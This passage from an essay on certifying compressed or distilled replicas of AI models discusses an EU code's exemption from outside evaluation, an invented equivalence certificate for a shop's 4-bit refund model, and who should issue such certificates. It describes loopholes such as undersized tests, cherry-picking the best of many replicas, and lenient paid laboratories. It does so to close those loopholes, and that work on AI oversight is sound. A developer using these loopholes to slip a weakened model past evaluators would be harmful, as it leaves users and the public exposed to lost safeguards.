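Few makers of replicas could use this rule. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. The code presumes that a company knows enough about its own models. It presumes the same about someone else's model only if the company has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights. A lab that distils Claude from its answers doesn't have this information, and someone who compresses a downloaded model has the weights but may lack the rest. The rule is most useful to a developer with several related models of its own.

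It also sets a different standard from equivalence. A model that scores lower than the reference on everything meets the benchmark condition, which makes sense for dangerous abilities but not for refusals. A student that had lost some skill and most of its teacher's safeguards would still meet the benchmark condition, so the third condition would have to exclude it.

That condition has a weakness, because a company that hasn't compared how two models refuse has no known difference to report. The code reduces this risk by requiring internal tests of a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, but it gives no number for a "negligible" error and no minimum number of questions. A company could therefore run a small test and treat a worrying increase as noise. The required safety margin should prevent this if the AI Office insists on it.

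Others have criticised the scope of the exemption. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, welcomes the requirement for outside evaluation but warns that "potential loopholes remain". A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gave the example of a company releasing Haiku, Sonnet and Opus together. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that an earlier draft weakened the code overall, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

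The exemption is defensible because outside evaluators are scarce, and repeating every test on a smaller version of a well-tested model would use time they could spend on a new model. The code's preamble says that companies need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

The code has one other shortcut of this kind. A company doesn't have to protect a model's weights to the code's security standard if anyone can download a more capable model. This comparison uses only capability, which is sensible here because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

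### An example certificate

Suppose the refund shop wants to replace its open-weight model with a 4-bit copy. This invented certificate covers that one replacement:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original | File hash of the weights; exact versions of the serving software and chip; temperature zero |
| Replica | The same details for the 4-bit copy |
| Instructions and tools | Version numbers of the system prompt, chat template and tool list, identical for both models |
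| Use | Refund decisions and account questions in English, in the shop's web chat |
| Prompt distribution | Random requests from September to November 2026, with account requests sampled separately |
| Baseline | The original changed 0.4% of its own decisions when run on three different days |
| Judges | Two trained employees who don't know which model answered, and a third to settle disagreements |
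| Scoring | Published code, with its version number |
| Private probes | Chosen by the issuer after the seller had submitted the replica's hash |
| Expiry | Six months after issue, or on any change to the items above |

A certificate has to identify the replica's specific file, not just the compression method used to make it. GPTQ and AWQ use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. When Singh changed only that sample, the ranking of the two methods reversed in five of eight comparisons. In the Qwen example, GPTQ ranged from 2.2 points ahead to 2.3 points behind.

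The scoring code matters just as much. Singh scored the same answers from one small model under two standard settings and got accuracies of 23.2% and 56.6%. The stricter setting rejected many correct answers because they included a dollar sign.

The second part of the certificate gives the results:

| Behaviour | Margin | Probes | Result | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refund decisions | 1 point either way | 3,000 requests | −0.3 points (−0.9 to +0.2) | Yes |
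| Changed refund decisions | At most 5% | The same 3,000 | 3.4% (up to 4.0%) | Yes |
| Approvals where the original denied | At most 1% | The same 3,000 | 0.6% (up to 0.9%) | Yes |
| Card numbers given to callers who failed the identity check | At most 0.1% | 3,000 past requests | None (up to 0.1%) | Yes |
| Refusals of harmless account questions | At most 1 point more | 1,500 questions | +0.2 points (up to +0.5) | Yes |
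| Attack scripts that obtain a card number | At most 3 points more | 200 private scripts, 100 attempts each | +1.5 points (up to +3.7) | Not shown |

The first row gives a 90% interval, and the others give 95% upper bounds. The fourth row uses the rule of three. In a pilot, the models differed in correctness on 3% of requests. The formula gives about 2,570 requests for that rate, so the shop chose 3,000 for the first row.

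The margins should depend on how much harm a mistake does. If the shop handles ten million requests a day, one percentage point of accuracy is 100,000 decisions a day. The shop might well want a tighter margin, but a half-point margin would take over 10,000 labelled requests to test.

A seller would most like to leave out the last row. The 200 scripts didn't show that the replica is as resistant to attack as the original, though it may be. The shop could run more scripts, or have separate software check identities before the model can access a card number. Even if the replica passed, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack in the scripts.

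If the certificate requires every row to pass, adding rows makes it harder for a good replica to pass without making it easier for a bad one. With six independent tests that each have 80% power, an equivalent replica would pass them all only 26% of the time, so the issuer should plan larger samples than the formula gives.

Retesting should begin well before the expiry date. Each week the shop could compare a few hundred of the replica's past decisions with the original's. It should also retest if the mix of requests changes or a serious mistake occurs. This requires access to the original. If its developer has withdrawn it, the shop might compare the next replica with the current one, but the differences can add up. The third of three successive copies, each within 2 points of the one before, could be 6 points from the original.

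### Who could issue it

The seller has the replica and can test it cheaply, but profits if it passes. The seller can also make many replicas and submit the best one. If 20 replicas are all exactly at the edge of the margin, each has up to a 5% chance of wrongly passing, and the chance that at least one does is as high as 64%. The FDA deals with a similar problem by requiring generic drug makers to submit every equivalence study of the same formulation, including the failures. They must also keep samples of the tested products for five years. A model seller could likewise keep the exact files it tested and log every test.

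The original's developer knows the model best and may have the only copy of its weights. But it often competes with the sellers of replicas, as Moonshot does with the companies it tests. It may want strict margins for rivals, or lenient ones if good hosting makes its model more popular. If someone distilled the model without permission, the developer has no reason to help certify the result.

Buyers have the relevant requests and suffer from the mistakes, so they are best placed to choose the test prompts and equivalence margins. But many lack the staff to run the tests, and a manager who has already promised savings may not want to find a problem.

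An independent laboratory could do the testing, but if sellers pay for the tests and choose the laboratory, they may pick a lenient one. The laboratory also needs to keep its test prompts private. The European code forbids signatories from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test prompts without permission, and a contract for a replica could include the same rule.

Government bodies have less reason to please sellers and could demand to see failed results, but they can't test every shop's replica on that shop's traffic. The people who drafted the European code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people just to oversee the most advanced models.

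In drug approval, the manufacturer pays for the study, but the regulator sets the margin and sees all the results. RAPS notes that the FDA may also revise a product's equivalence rating if problems appear. For an ordinary replica, the seller could pay, the buyer could set the margins and supply the requests, and a laboratory chosen by the buyer could pick the probes and run the tests. The laboratory would publish every result and withdraw the certificate if the replica failed later checks. For a replica that could help someone build a weapon, the buyer shouldn't set the margins, because most of the harm would fall on other people.
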